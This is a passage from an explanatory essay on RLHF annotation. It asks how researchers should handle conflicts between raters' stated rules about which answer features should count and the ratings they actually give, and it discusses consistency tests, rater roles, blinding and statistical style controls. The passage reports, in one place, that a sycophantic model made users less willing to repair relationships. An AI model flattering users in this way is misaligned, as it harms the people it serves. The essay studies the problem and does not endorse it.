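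The 18.6% shows that the labels depend on whose ratings researchers keep, but not that the filtered labels are better. Part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the scale, because a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, even if she hardly reads the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

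All of this evidence concerns ratings, but a researcher could apply the same tests to verdicts. She could ask raters whether length should count, then ask them again two weeks later. She could also reword the question in terms of brevity, and ask some raters about length before completeness and others about completeness first. To test consistency across items, she could check whether someone who says appearance should not count gives the same answer about headings, lists and bold type.

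Filtering out inconsistent raters could also change the majority verdict. Suppose 60 of 100 raters answer consistently, and 36 of them say that length should not count. Of the 40 inconsistent raters, 12 say the same the first time they are asked. Filtering then raises the share who reject length from 48% to 60%. The researcher might conclude that raters as a group disapprove of rewarding length, even though 40 of them had no settled view.

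None of the four tests would reveal that two people understand a word differently, because each can still answer with perfect consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If a researcher asks whether warmth should count, one rater may think of a friendly greeting and another of concern for the user's feelings. Their verdicts could differ even though they agree about every actual reply. The researcher would have to ask them what they mean by the word, or show them examples.

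### Who vouches for the verdict?

A sceptic could object that the procedure leads to a regress. A researcher who distrusts a rater's preference for long answers asks the rater whether length should influence approval. But the rater's verdict is another judgment by the same person, and it may depend on wording, timing or motive. The researcher could ask whether the wording should have affected the verdict, but the answer may depend on how that question is worded, so she would need a further verdict to check it. If she stops, she has accepted a judgment without checking it, and the sceptic will ask why she did not simply accept the ratings. If she uses the ratings to confirm the verdict, she has assumed what she set out to test.

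Judgments of the same kind can support one another, contrary to this argument's assumption that only a higher judgment can support them. Witnesses' accounts do this, provided the witnesses did not all hear the story from the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues base their proposed tests on this idea. They hold that a genuine preference should appear consistently under conditions that are equivalent in theory. For example, a rater might say on two different days that length should not count, whether the question mentions length or brevity and whether it comes first or last. The wording, order and day then can't easily explain her answer, so her judgments support one another without a higher one.

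Matching answers to differently worded questions are evidence that a rater has a settled view. Suppose a rater with a settled view gives it 90% of the time, while a rater without one answers yes or no at random. If a researcher asks the question four times, changing the wording, order and day, all four answers will match about 66% of the time for the first rater and 12.5% of the time for the second. Four matching answers are therefore about five times as likely from the rater with a settled view.

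The calculation fails if something other than a settled view pushes all four answers in the same direction. A rater who wants to look sensible will reject flattery however and whenever the question is asked. A rater without a view may also have a habit of saying no, and would then likely give four negative answers to four similar questions. The researcher can partly correct for this habit by reversing some questions, so that a consistent rater has to say yes to some and no to others.

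A more persistent difficulty is that someone has to decide which questions are equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues decided this themselves for the harmful requests, and a critic could dispute their decision for the two about the reactor. The regress seems to return, because the researcher needs a judgment about meaning before she can test a judgment about relevance. But the judgment about meaning is usually easier, and for length and brevity it is a matter of logic. In less clear cases, the researcher can ask other people whether two wordings mean the same thing, without asking them whether the feature should count.

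Agreement is therefore evidence that a rater has a settled view, but not that the view is correct. It also isn't a reason to trust her verdict over her ratings, because her ratings may be just as consistent. She may, for example, choose the longer answer every day, whichever order the answers appear in.

### What each safeguard misses

The safeguards in the table follow from the evidence on hiring, surveys and repeated choices. Researchers have tried most of them on other kinds of judgment, so it is uncertain how well they would work for verdicts about AI responses.

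| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | What it fails to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the verdict before showing any answers | Raters adjust the standard to suit an answer they like | Biases they already had, and vague standards that they can reinterpret later |
| Ask about the same difference in two or more equivalent wordings, and reverse some questions | One word, or a habit of saying yes or no, determines the verdict | Influences that all the wordings share |
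| Vary the order of questions | An earlier question affects the answer to a later one | An individual's dependence on order, if each person sees only one order |
| Repeat some questions after a week or two | The verdict reflects a mood or a guess | Stable errors, and answers that raters repeat from memory |
| Offer "no view" as an answer | Raters invent a verdict because they have to give one | Raters who don't realise that they have no view, and raters who use the option to save effort |
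| Ask raters to explain a word or give an example | Raters understand the feature differently | Raters who define a word in the same way but apply it differently |
| Show raters their conflicting verdicts and let them revise | A rater misread a question or hadn't noticed the conflict | Revisions that she makes only to look consistent |

A rater who sees two wordings of a question on the same page may try to make her answers match, so it is better to ask the second later in the session or on another day. By then, though, she may have changed her mind for a good reason. Researchers can repeat some questions word for word to measure how often verdicts change even when the wording doesn't. If 10% of raters change their verdict when the wording stays the same and 25% when it differs, the new wording probably accounts for about 15 of those 25 percentage points.

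The researcher does not need to repeat every question. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a few repeated items can reveal something about data quality. From the eight questions in the earlier sample, she might repeat those about length and warmth in condolences, once in the same words and once reworded. She would learn little about each rater from so few answers, but she could estimate how often verdicts change across the group.

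The researcher then has to decide what to do with raters whose verdicts keep changing. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, redesigning the questions when people construct their preferences on the spot, and fixing the procedure when it produces artifacts. An unstable verdict can't establish a mismatch in any of these cases. But if she leaves unstable raters out, the rest may not be typical, as in the example where the majority verdict on length reversed. She should report the share of raters with no stable verdict and give the results with and without them.

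## When verdict and rating conflict, which should be trusted?

Repeating and rewording a question can show that a rater has a settled view, but her ratings may be just as settled. Suppose a rater compares pairs of answers to people who need help with a spreadsheet. Both answers in each pair give the same instructions, but one adds a sympathetic remark. She has said several times that tone should not count when someone wants technical help. Yet she picks the sympathetic answer in 80 of 100 pairs where the user sounds upset, and in 65 of 100 where the user sounds calm. A researcher who trusts her verdict will treat both preferences as mistakes, while one who trusts her ratings will conclude that her rule was too strict.

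### The case for the verdict

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that correcting people by standards they already accept imposes nothing on them. They take the idea from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote in 1976 that Americans knew too little about the death penalty to judge it and would find it unacceptable if they knew more. They compare a corrected judgment to a speaker's knowledge of her language, which she still has when she is tired and garbles a sentence.

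The spreadsheet rater's verdict has some of the advantages they describe. She gave it when she wasn't reading a sympathetic remark, and she meant it to apply to every user who wanted technical help. If she says a remark charmed her into choosing an answer that was no better than the other, correcting her rating only does what she was trying to do.

But the argument supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. Most people agree that judgments should not rest on ignorance, confusion or bias. The rater's rule about tone is much more specific, and she may hold it less firmly. Her verdict could itself rest on ignorance if, for example, she imagined calm users when she gave it. Better information could then lead her to give up the rule and keep the ratings. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also treat corrected judgments only as evidence of what is right, and accept that such judgments could sometimes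 be wrong.

Their comparison with language can even support the ratings. Many English speakers say that a sentence should never end with a preposition, yet they often end their own sentences with one. A linguist who wants to describe what these speakers know goes by which sentences sound right to them and ignores the rule they recite. The rater may have picked up her rule about tone in much the same way, and it may never have guided her better judgments.

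### Wanting the right things to move you

Another defence of the verdict is that some of a person's attitudes are more fully her own than others. The best-known version is in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand it, but doesn't want it to make him take the drug. An unwilling addict has both the craving and a desire to resist it, and he wants the desire to resist to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls this kind of second-order desire a second-order volition. He regards having such volitions as "essential to being a person" (quoted in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, 2004).

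The rater could resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict. She enjoys a sympathetic answer but wants to choose based on how clear the instructions are. When she picks the sympathetic answer anyway, her rating reflects the influence of sympathy, even though her verdict is that clarity should decide. On Frankfurt's view, we should use her verdict to determine which influence she endorses.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, replied that a second-order desire is still only a desire. If a craving conflicts with a desire to resist it, a further desire about which should win is one more desire in the conflict, and being about the others gives it no special authority. Frankfurt had said that a person can settle the conflict by committing decisively to one of her desires, but people can be decisive about questions they have hardly thought through. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt's later articles put more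 emphasis on which attitudes a person identifies with wholeheartedly. That would count against a rater who recites her rule about tone but doesn't mind breaking it.

Watson distinguishes what people value from what they merely want. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racket without seeing anything good in doing so. He would be right to disown this urge because he places no value on acting on it, and he doesn't need a second-order desire to recognize that.

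This seems to favor trusting the verdict, since it reflects what the rater values in an answer. But a rating can reflect her values too. If she picks the warm answer because she thinks an upset person needs some kindness, she is judging that answer to be better, which is unlike the squash player's urge. Her general judgment about tone then conflicts with her judgments about these particular answers. If she instead says that the remark was pleasant but made the answer no better, her rating does look like an urge she can disown. The researcher could ask her about some of the conflicting pairs, "Do you think this answer is better, or did you just like it?" Her reply might be mistaken, as reports of influence often are, but it would distinguish two kinds of conflict that look the same in her choices.

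Smith and Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Desires and Beliefs*, point out that people can identify with their beliefs to a greater or lesser degree, just as they can with their desires, but that Frankfurt's account does not readily extend to beliefs. A rating records which answer the rater thinks is better, so it is at least as much like a belief as a desire. When two of our beliefs conflict, we normally ask what evidence there is for each, and we don't favor a belief just because it is general.

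### The case for the rating

People sometimes respond to a good reason that they can't state, or that doesn't count as a reason under their stated principles. The standard example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, although everyone around him has taught him that this is theft. He decides to turn Jim in, but when two men hunting for runaways question him, he lies to protect Jim and then blames himself for weakness.

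Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), describes this as a conflict between Huck's sympathy and a bad morality, in which sympathy is the better guide. Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). On her reading, Huck has spent enough time with Jim to see him as a fellow human being, and this perception stops him from handing Jim over. He therefore acts for a good moral reason, even though he believes he is doing wrong.

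The spreadsheet rater may also have noticed something she has never put into words. Perhaps she has seen that upset people follow instructions better after a kind word, but did not think of this when the researcher asked about tone. Her ratings would then reflect knowledge that her verdict leaves out, and correcting the ratings to match the verdict would remove that knowledge.

Huck's story is persuasive because its readers already know that slavery is wrong. It shows that a response to a case can be wiser than a principle, but not how often this happens. Disgust or fear could just as easily lead someone to break decent principles. Bennett also discusses Heinrich Himmler, who thought it admirable to carry out mass murder despite any sympathy for the victims. Bennett recommends checking principles against sympathies, and keeping the principles for moments when sympathy fails, rather than always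 following feelings.

We also need to be careful about deciding which attitude is "really" someone's own. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes research on how people judge a character who rejects one of her own desires. People think a rejected desire to do something bad is not part of her true self, but they tend to think a rejected desire to do something good is. A researcher may judge a rater in the same way. If he disapproves of flattery, he will see her verdict against it as what she really thinks, and her fondness for flattering answers as a lapse. He would then be applying his own standard while believing he was applying hers.

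Some experimental evidence suggests that asking for reasons can make judgments worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for *Consumer Reports*. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. The average was only 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler think that people who analyse their reasons focus on whatever is plausible and easy to put into words, then change their ratings to fit. They found a similar effect among students choosing university courses.

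The jam experiment was small, and the experts' ranking is a debatable standard for which jams students should enjoy. The students also listed their reasons immediately before rating, so the experiment examined how reasoning can disturb a rating and did not compare ratings with general rules the students had stated at another time. Researchers who want both verdicts and ratings should therefore leave some time between them. But if Wilson and Schooler's explanation is right, verdicts may have a similar fault. A rater who thinks about what should count may concentrate on features with familiar names, such as accuracy and length, and overlook something that she responds to for good reason but would struggle to describe.

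### Adjusting the rule and the ratings together

When a verdict and a rating conflict, either one can be revised. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman described how people justify rules of inference. They change a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they won't change. John Rawls applied this method to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end point reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and judgments fit together after she has adjusted both. He excludes from the start any judgments she made hesitantly, or when she was upset or stood to gain.

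Suppose the researcher shows the spreadsheet rater a sample of her choices. The rater decides that a kind word was part of a good answer for the upset users, and that her rule had overlooked such people. She finds no reason to prefer the warm answers to calm users and says they simply charmed her. She changes her rule so that warmth may count if the user is distressed. The table compares her choices with the results that each view would accept.

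| | Upset users: warm answer wins | Calm users: warm answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Her actual choices | 80 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Trust the verdict | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Trust the ratings | 80 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Adjust both | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The 80 in the last row is provisional. Her new rule allows warmth to count for upset users but doesn't specify how much, so it gives no reason to change those ratings.

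Because she added this condition after seeing her ratings, it may only be an excuse for them. The revised rule is more credible if she can give a reason for the exception and if other people can tell, without seeing her ratings, which users are distressed. The researcher can then give her new pairs to rate. If she still picks the warm answer for calm users 65 times out of 100, her ratings conflict with a rule she has reconsidered while looking at the relevant cases, and the argument for correcting the ratings is much stronger.

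Reflective equilibrium also has limits that testing can't remove. Two raters can start from different views and reach different equilibria, and a person can make her views consistent by discarding the better ones. If Huck had trained himself to feel no sympathy for Jim, his feelings and his principles would have agreed. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's lottery experiment, some participants saw a conflict and did not resolve it.

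### Whose standard is the rater applying?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the rater's own standard is what matters, but whether it does depends on why developers asked for her ratings. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers seldom make their reason clear, and distinguishes three roles that raters can have.

A rater who serves as an extension of the developers applies the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to consider. Coyne places the raters in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, in this group. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they considered how often prospective raters agreed with them.

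A rater who serves as evidence tells developers something they don't already know, such as whether a statement is true or what a community believes or prefers. Developers who disagree with her still have a reason to change the model, because she may be right.

When raters serve as authorities, developers have a reason to act on their judgment because of who the raters are, whether or not that judgment is correct. Coyne compares such raters to a small legislature. He thinks that a single rater lacks this authority, but that a randomly chosen, representative group could have it if the developers agree to be bound by its decisions.

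The last column of this table works out what each role implies for a mismatch.

| Role | Purpose of the ratings | What to do about a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | To reproduce the developers' judgment | Apply the developers' standard, and use the verdict to check whether the rater has understood it |
| Evidence about a fact | To find out what is true | Trust whichever of the two follows the fact more closely |
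| Evidence about a community | To estimate what people believe or prefer | Report both, since they may measure different things |
| Authority | To let a representative group decide | Return the conflict to the group |

If the rater is an extension of the developers, the argument from her own standards no longer applies, because she has agreed to use theirs. Developers who want a plain style can correct for her preference for warm answers even if she thinks warmth should count, and those who want a friendly style can leave her ratings alone even if she thinks tone is irrelevant. Coyne favours this role for tone because he thinks that there is no objectively correct tone, that developers have a right to decide how their own product addresses people, and that raters can at most tell them what customers like. This is plausible for a choice between an excited and a neutral greeting, but less so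 for flattery. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to a sycophantic model became less willing to repair their relationships, so its tone also affected people who had never used the product.

On factual matters, whichever is more accurate should be trusted. If a rater says that a confident tone should not count but is swayed by it, her ratings will probably contain more mistakes than if she had followed her verdict, since annotators in the study by Hosking et al. missed more errors in assertive answers. Coyne gives the example of a medication dose, where he says that developers have no advantage over raters. Most raters have no advantage over developers either, so his advice to choose raters for their expertise matters more here than the choice between an untrained rater's verdict and her ratings.

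When developers want to know what a community thinks, they shouldn't discard raters whose verdicts and ratings conflict. Removing people who disapprove of flattery but enjoy it, for example, would make the sample less representative. Their verdicts are evidence of what the community would defend, and their ratings are evidence of what it responds to. The developers have to say which of these they were trying to estimate.

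If raters have authority, developers can't simply choose whichever of the raters' two answers they prefer. When a legislature passes a general rule and then a measure that breaks it, the legislature has to resolve the conflict itself. If developers resolve the raters' conflict for them, they have taken the decision back. Coyne warns against describing raters as independent while keeping control over the results, because this makes developers look less responsible for any harm than they are.

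Because this authority belongs to the group, the group's verdict can conflict with its ratings even when every rater follows her own rule. Suppose 60 of 100 raters say that length should not count, and choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers half the time. The other 40 say that length should count and always choose the longer one. The longer answer wins 70% of the comparisons, although a majority has rejected length as a reason. Showing each rater her own choices would not resolve the conflict, since every rater has been consistent. The group would have to decide whether the majority's rule should also govern the minority's ratings. Coyne regards majority rule as a common starting point for settling disagreements, but says that the choice needs further moral argument.

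His distinction suggests another innocent explanation for a mismatch. The InstructGPT instructions asked raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that this leaves unclear whose idea of these qualities to use. If a researcher asks such a rater whether tone should count, she may answer according to what she thinks the company wants, and then rate according to her own taste. She hasn't broken her own rule, because her verdict was about the company's standard. A researcher can reduce this confusion by naming the same standard in both tasks. For example, he could ask whether warmth should count under company policy, and then which answer best fits that policy.

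### Checking both against outcomes

When ratings are supposed to track something that can be measured independently, researchers can check whether the verdict or the ratings track it better. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with forecasts of world events. Its main data come from a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, in which people estimated the probabilities of events and often explained their estimates in writing. In the last season, other forecasters read some of these explanations, without seeing the probabilities, and rated how useful they were on a five-point scale. The analysis covers 58,104 ratings of 5,190 explanations.

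The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If someone gave an event an 80% chance and it happened, the score is 0.04. They compared this with the score of the median of the previous 11 forecasts on the same question. If that median was 60%, its score is 0.16, and the forecaster beat it by 0.12.

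Longer explanations received much higher ratings. An explanation's average rating had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of its word count. The accuracy of the forecast had a correlation of −0.03 with that measure of length and only 0.07 with the ratings.

Karvetski and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as relying on facts or expressing extreme confidence. They used length and the 50 most common patterns to predict both the ratings and accuracy. Length had the largest weight in predicting the ratings but a small negative weight in predicting accuracy. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a bad forecast, yet it had almost no effect on the ratings. The raters therefore gave too much weight to length and too little to extreme confidence, at least as guides to accuracy.

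A rater who had said that length should not count as a sign of an accurate forecast would have been right, and these outcomes would support correcting her ratings. They would also show that a rater was wrong if she believed longer explanations come with better forecasts and rated accordingly, even though her verdict and ratings would agree.

The instructions given to the raters weaken the case against them. The researchers had asked them to judge usefulness, with a checklist that included comparing similar past events, considering other perspectives and allowing for unlikely developments. An explanation that does more of these things will usually be longer, and it may teach the reader something even if its forecast is no better. The analysis with 50 patterns should remove some of this effect, but a language model's scores from 0 to 2 measure only roughly how much an explanation covers, so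 length may still have been a proxy for coverage.

The outcome of one event is also a noisy measure of a forecast's quality, because an event correctly given a 10% chance will sometimes happen. This noise lowers every correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts. When Karvetski and colleagues averaged accuracy over at least ten questions per person, forecasters who wrote more were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.24 across the tournament. A reader who knows nothing else about a forecaster therefore has some reason to treat length as a sign of skill, even though it is almost no help in telling which individual forecasts are better.

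The ratings also tracked the accuracy of individual forecasts slightly better than a score based on the reasoning patterns in a second dataset, which had 42,809 explanations of newer forecasts. The correlations with accuracy were 0.19 for the ratings and 0.16 for the score. Raters in this dataset judged how helpful each explanation was, and they again favoured length, with a correlation of 0.53. Raters can thus strongly favour length and still give ratings that contain useful information about accuracy, which researchers could lose if they discarded the ratings.

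Measuring an outcome can settle a conflict between verdict and rating only for the purpose that outcome reflects. For the spreadsheet answers, a researcher could record how often users repair their formulas. If upset users succeed more often with the warm version, the rater's choices were a better guide to practical help than her rule. If they succeed equally often with both versions, the result supports her rule, unless she thinks comforting upset users is worth doing for its own sake.

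## How can a relevance verdict be used to correct ratings?

Suppose the spreadsheet rater reviews her choices and still says that a sympathetic remark should earn no credit from calm users. A researcher who accepts her verdict can act on it in four ways: hide such remarks before she rates, tell her to ignore them while she rates, subtract their effect from the ratings afterward, or change the reward model's training data.

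### Hiding the feature

In the 1960s, leading American orchestras began putting a screen between auditioning musicians and the judges, a practice psychologists call blinding. *Exploring Preferences for 'Blinding' One's Own Judgment* (Fath, 2020) reports that women made up less than 10% of these orchestras in the first half of the 20th century and about 25% by the mid-1990s, though screens were probably not the only reason for the increase.

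A researcher can blind raters to an answer's source by removing the label. Similarly, the public voting site LMArena counts only the votes that people cast on its video leaderboards before they learn which models made the videos, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). The site also discards conversations, accounting for less than 4% of votes, in which a user tries to make a model reveal its identity. Voters may still recognise a model by its phrasing.

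Tone is much harder to hide from raters than a label. Removing a label leaves the answer unchanged, but the words that make an answer warm are part of the answer. An editor could rewrite both answers in a neutral tone, but the ratings would then apply to the rewritten answers, while the reward model has to score the originals.

Even when hiding a feature is easy, people often choose to see it. In one of Fath's experiments, 273 people graded a stranger's list of uses for a brick, believing that their grades would help decide who won a prize. They could first look at the stranger's name and photograph, which showed an obese man. In the group that simply chose whether to look, 46% looked. A second group first had to say whether they should look, and only 18.4% said yes. People who looked gave the list an average grade of 46 out of 100, while those who didn't gave it 55.

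People who look may be harsher graders anyway, but another experiment suggests this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Participants estimated how often someone had succeeded at a task, and the true figure was 69%. Some could choose whether to first read a profile that mentioned a poor mathematics score. Those who chose to read it guessed 64% on average, and those who had to read it guessed 65%. People who chose not to read it and people who never had the option both guessed 70% on average.

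Asking for the verdict first can change what people do. Fath had 803 people with managerial experience assess a job applicant. When they were just given the choice, 37.6% asked to see the name and photograph, compared with 21.5% of those who were first asked whether they should see them in order to be unbiased. In six similar experiments, the share was 37% to 49% without that question and 19% to 27% with it. In the brick experiment it fell from 46% to 39%, which could be due to chance. In another experiment, offering people money for accuracy made no detectable difference.

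Accepting a rule made no such difference in the lottery experiments, but the managers only had to tick a box to follow their rule. A rater who wants to ignore tone has to apply her verdict in every comparison.

Fath, Larrick and Soll (2022), in *Blinding curiosity*, attribute much of the looking to curiosity. This suggests an easy remedy, promising raters that they can see the source after rating. In their experiments, people who knew they would learn the information later were less inclined to look at it first.

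People also fail to hide features whose influence is less obvious. Fath, Larrick and Soll (2023), in *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring*, gave 798 people with hiring experience a checklist of facts about an applicant. Only 17% chose to see the applicant's race or gender when these were listed, but 37.3% chose to see a name or photograph, which often reveals both. People chose potentially biasing items less often when they had to request them (22.3% of the time) than when they had to decline them (32.1%). A researcher should therefore leave the source out unless a rater asks for it.

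If researchers hide a feature because of a mistaken verdict, nobody can correct the resulting errors from the ratings. A rater who can't check the dose of a medicine has good reason to care whether a doctor wrote the answer. Without that information, she may reward whichever answer sounds more professional. A similar problem arose in hiring when "ban the box" policies stopped employers from seeing applicants' criminal records. Fath describes a 2017 study by Agan and Starr which found that discrimination against Black applicants increased, presumably because employers used race to guess at the record they could no longer see. When the source matters to a rater only as a sign of accuracy, the researcher can reduce this risk by giving her a fact-check instead.

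### Telling raters to ignore it

Courts often ask jurors to ignore evidence they have already heard, with poor results. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported on research by the political scientist Jonathan Casper into lawsuits against the police over illegal searches. Jurors awarded punitive damages in more than 65% of cases when the search had found nothing or they didn't know what it had found, but in only 52% when they knew it had uncovered wrongdoing, even though this was not supposed to count.

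Jurors may be more likely to follow an instruction to disregard evidence if they accept the reason for it. Kassin and Sommers tested this in 1997 with mock jurors who learned of a wiretap that incriminated a murder defendant. Jurors largely ignored the recording when the judge excluded it as barely intelligible, but it still made them more likely to convict when the judge excluded it as illegally obtained. *When Objections Backfire* discusses this experiment as evidence that jurors want to reach a just verdict, since an illegal recording may still be an excellent guide to guilt, unlike an unintelligible one. Steblay and colleagues reviewed more than 40 studies in 2006 and likewise concluded that instructions to disregard evidence worked especially badly when the judge gave no reason.

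The reason doesn't always make a difference. In *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts*, 288 mock jurors watched a simulated trial in which the judge stressed either the defendant's rights or the importance of an accurate verdict. The choice had no effect. But the inadmissible evidence against the defendant had not significantly raised the conviction rate, so an instruction to disregard it had little to correct. Some forbidden evidence may have little influence. In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, Engel, Golder and Rahal ran online experiments with 1,432 Americans and found that learning of a defendant's criminal history never made a conviction significantly more likely.

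Accepting the reason for ignoring information is not enough either. Judges presumably accept the rules of evidence more fully than jurors do, yet Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski found in 2005 that judges also often failed to ignore information they knew was inadmissible, though they succeeded with some kinds.

A rater who has decided that tone shouldn't influence her ratings is in a better position than most jurors, because she set the rule herself. She has less reason to feel the resentment described in *When Objections Backfire*, where jurors who were firmly warned to ignore testimony wanted to consider it even more. But she may still overcorrect, like the jurors in *Can jurors ignore inadmissible evidence* who try so hard to be fair that they lean towards the defendant. If a confident tone makes an answer seem more accurate to her, trying to ignore the tone may not help.

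Researchers could instead ask for separate scores on qualities such as accuracy and clarity. *Style Over Substance* (2025) tested this after finding that evaluators preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Separate scores considerably improved language models' evaluations, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations.

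The juror studies suggest that an instruction should explain why a feature is a poor guide to what the rater is judging. "In this set, the longer answers are no more accurate" is better than "Ignore length", if it is true. If length is a proxy for completeness, the instruction also has to tell raters to credit completeness, or they may stop rewarding thorough answers. Even then, headings may mislead them into thinking a thin answer is thorough. If the verdict behind the instruction is wrong, the mistake affects every rater who follows the instruction. The researcher should leave some raters without the instruction to see what it changed.

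### Subtracting the effect afterwards

Once the ratings are in, a researcher can estimate a feature's weight and remove its contribution. This is how LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, corrects its rankings for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method, which extends the Bradley–Terry model. Each AI model has a strength *s*, and the log-odds that model A beats model B are

s_A − s_B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄

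The four z's are differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The c's are their weights, which the regression estimates together with the strengths. Ranking the models by *s* gives the order expected if all answers had the same length and formatting.

LMSYS divides each difference between two answers by their total. A difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) is therefore 20/1,020, or 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then normalises these values. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, the length weight of 0.249 means that an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal answer wins about 56% of the time. Lists had a weight of 0.031, headings 0.024 and bold type 0.019.

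Small weights can still rearrange a leaderboard when the models are close. The table shows how some models' overall ranks in August 2024 changed.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May version) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

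Gemini 1.5 Pro's rank rose when LMSYS controlled for length, fell when it controlled for formatting, and did not change when it controlled for both. The rank therefore depended on which features LMSYS counted as style. LMSYS acknowledges that the choice of confounders is partly a matter of interpretation. It did not ask voters which features should count, and some of them may have thought that a clearly formatted answer deserved to win.

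In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added controls for emojis and tone. A language model classified the tone of the responses in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7, whose style was more neutral, rose. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. When a user asks for an insult, a negative tone is part of what she wanted, so a control that treats tone as mere style would remove credit the response deserved.

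A textbook chapter published by Manning objects to separating style from content because "Style is intertwined with what the information is." It attributes the high Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models to their more entertaining personality, and regards making models more fun as a real benefit. The objection is fair when analysts correct for style because they consider it superficial, but weaker when the voters themselves have rejected the feature being removed.

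A researcher would first ask voters which features should count. Suppose they accept lists but reject length. She should still include both in the regression, because the effect of an omitted feature can be wrongly attributed to an included one. When LMSYS controlled only for formatting, the weight on lists was 0.111, more than three times as high as when it also controlled for length. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so most of the apparent preference for lists seems to have been a preference for length. After estimating both weights, she would subtract only the effect of length, leaving the effect of lists in each model's rating.

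The list of features is never complete, though. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), about another leaderboard, includes loading time alongside length and formatting. Loading time isn't a property of the text, but impatient users may rate a slow model lower. *From Lists to Emojis* also names links, and finds that a reward model can become significantly biased towards a format even if less than 1% of its training data has that bias. A correction that misses a few features could therefore leave a lot of bias.

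Both Arena analyses are also observational. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that works through its reasoning step by step, which makes it both longer and more likely to be right. Subtracting the effect of length would then remove some credit for being right. Still, this correction is the easiest to undo because the original votes remain. A researcher who learns that a verdict was mistaken can rerun the regression without it.

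### Changing what the reward model learns from

Subtracting an effect from a leaderboard changes only the scores, but Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use people's statements about features to train the reward model itself. They borrow an idea from the study of conversation: someone who says she prefers a mushroom for its colour and shape has implied that its weight didn't matter.

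The method asks a person which of two items she prefers, which item she prefers on each feature, and which features mattered to her choice. The reward model treats the total reward as a weighted sum of rewards for the separate features. Training minimises

loss = (1 − w) × L(items) + w × L(features)

L(items) is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, summed over all pairs. L(features) is the same loss for the choices on individual features. Peng and colleagues found that *w* = 0.5 worked best.

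They then copy each pair and swap some or all of the features that the person didn't mention between the two items. For example, if item ⟨0, 1⟩ beat item ⟨10, 2⟩ and only the first feature mattered, then in the copy ⟨0, 2⟩ beats ⟨10, 1⟩. With six features, four of them unmentioned, one choice yields up to 15 new pairs.

For AI responses, a warm answer A that beat a neutral answer B would gain a copy in which neutral A beats warm B. Suppose the other features favour A by *d*, and the model gives warmth a weight *b*. The predicted log-odds for A are d + b in the original and d − b in the copy, and A wins both. The loss for the two together is

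ln(1 + e^(−(d + b))) + ln(1 + e^(−(d − b)))

This stays the same if *b* changes sign, and it rises as *b* moves away from zero, so training pushes the weight on warmth to zero.

Peng and colleagues first tested the method on simulated mushroom pickers. Each mushroom had six features, such as smell and texture, with three possible values each, and one, three or all six determined how good it was. The combined method learned the true rewards from fewer comparisons than training on choices alone, and its advantage was largest when few features mattered. The second task was booking flights, which had eight features. Real people had written descriptions of preferences, such as for certain airlines, and GPT-4 identified which features each description mentioned. The method again did better than training on choices alone.

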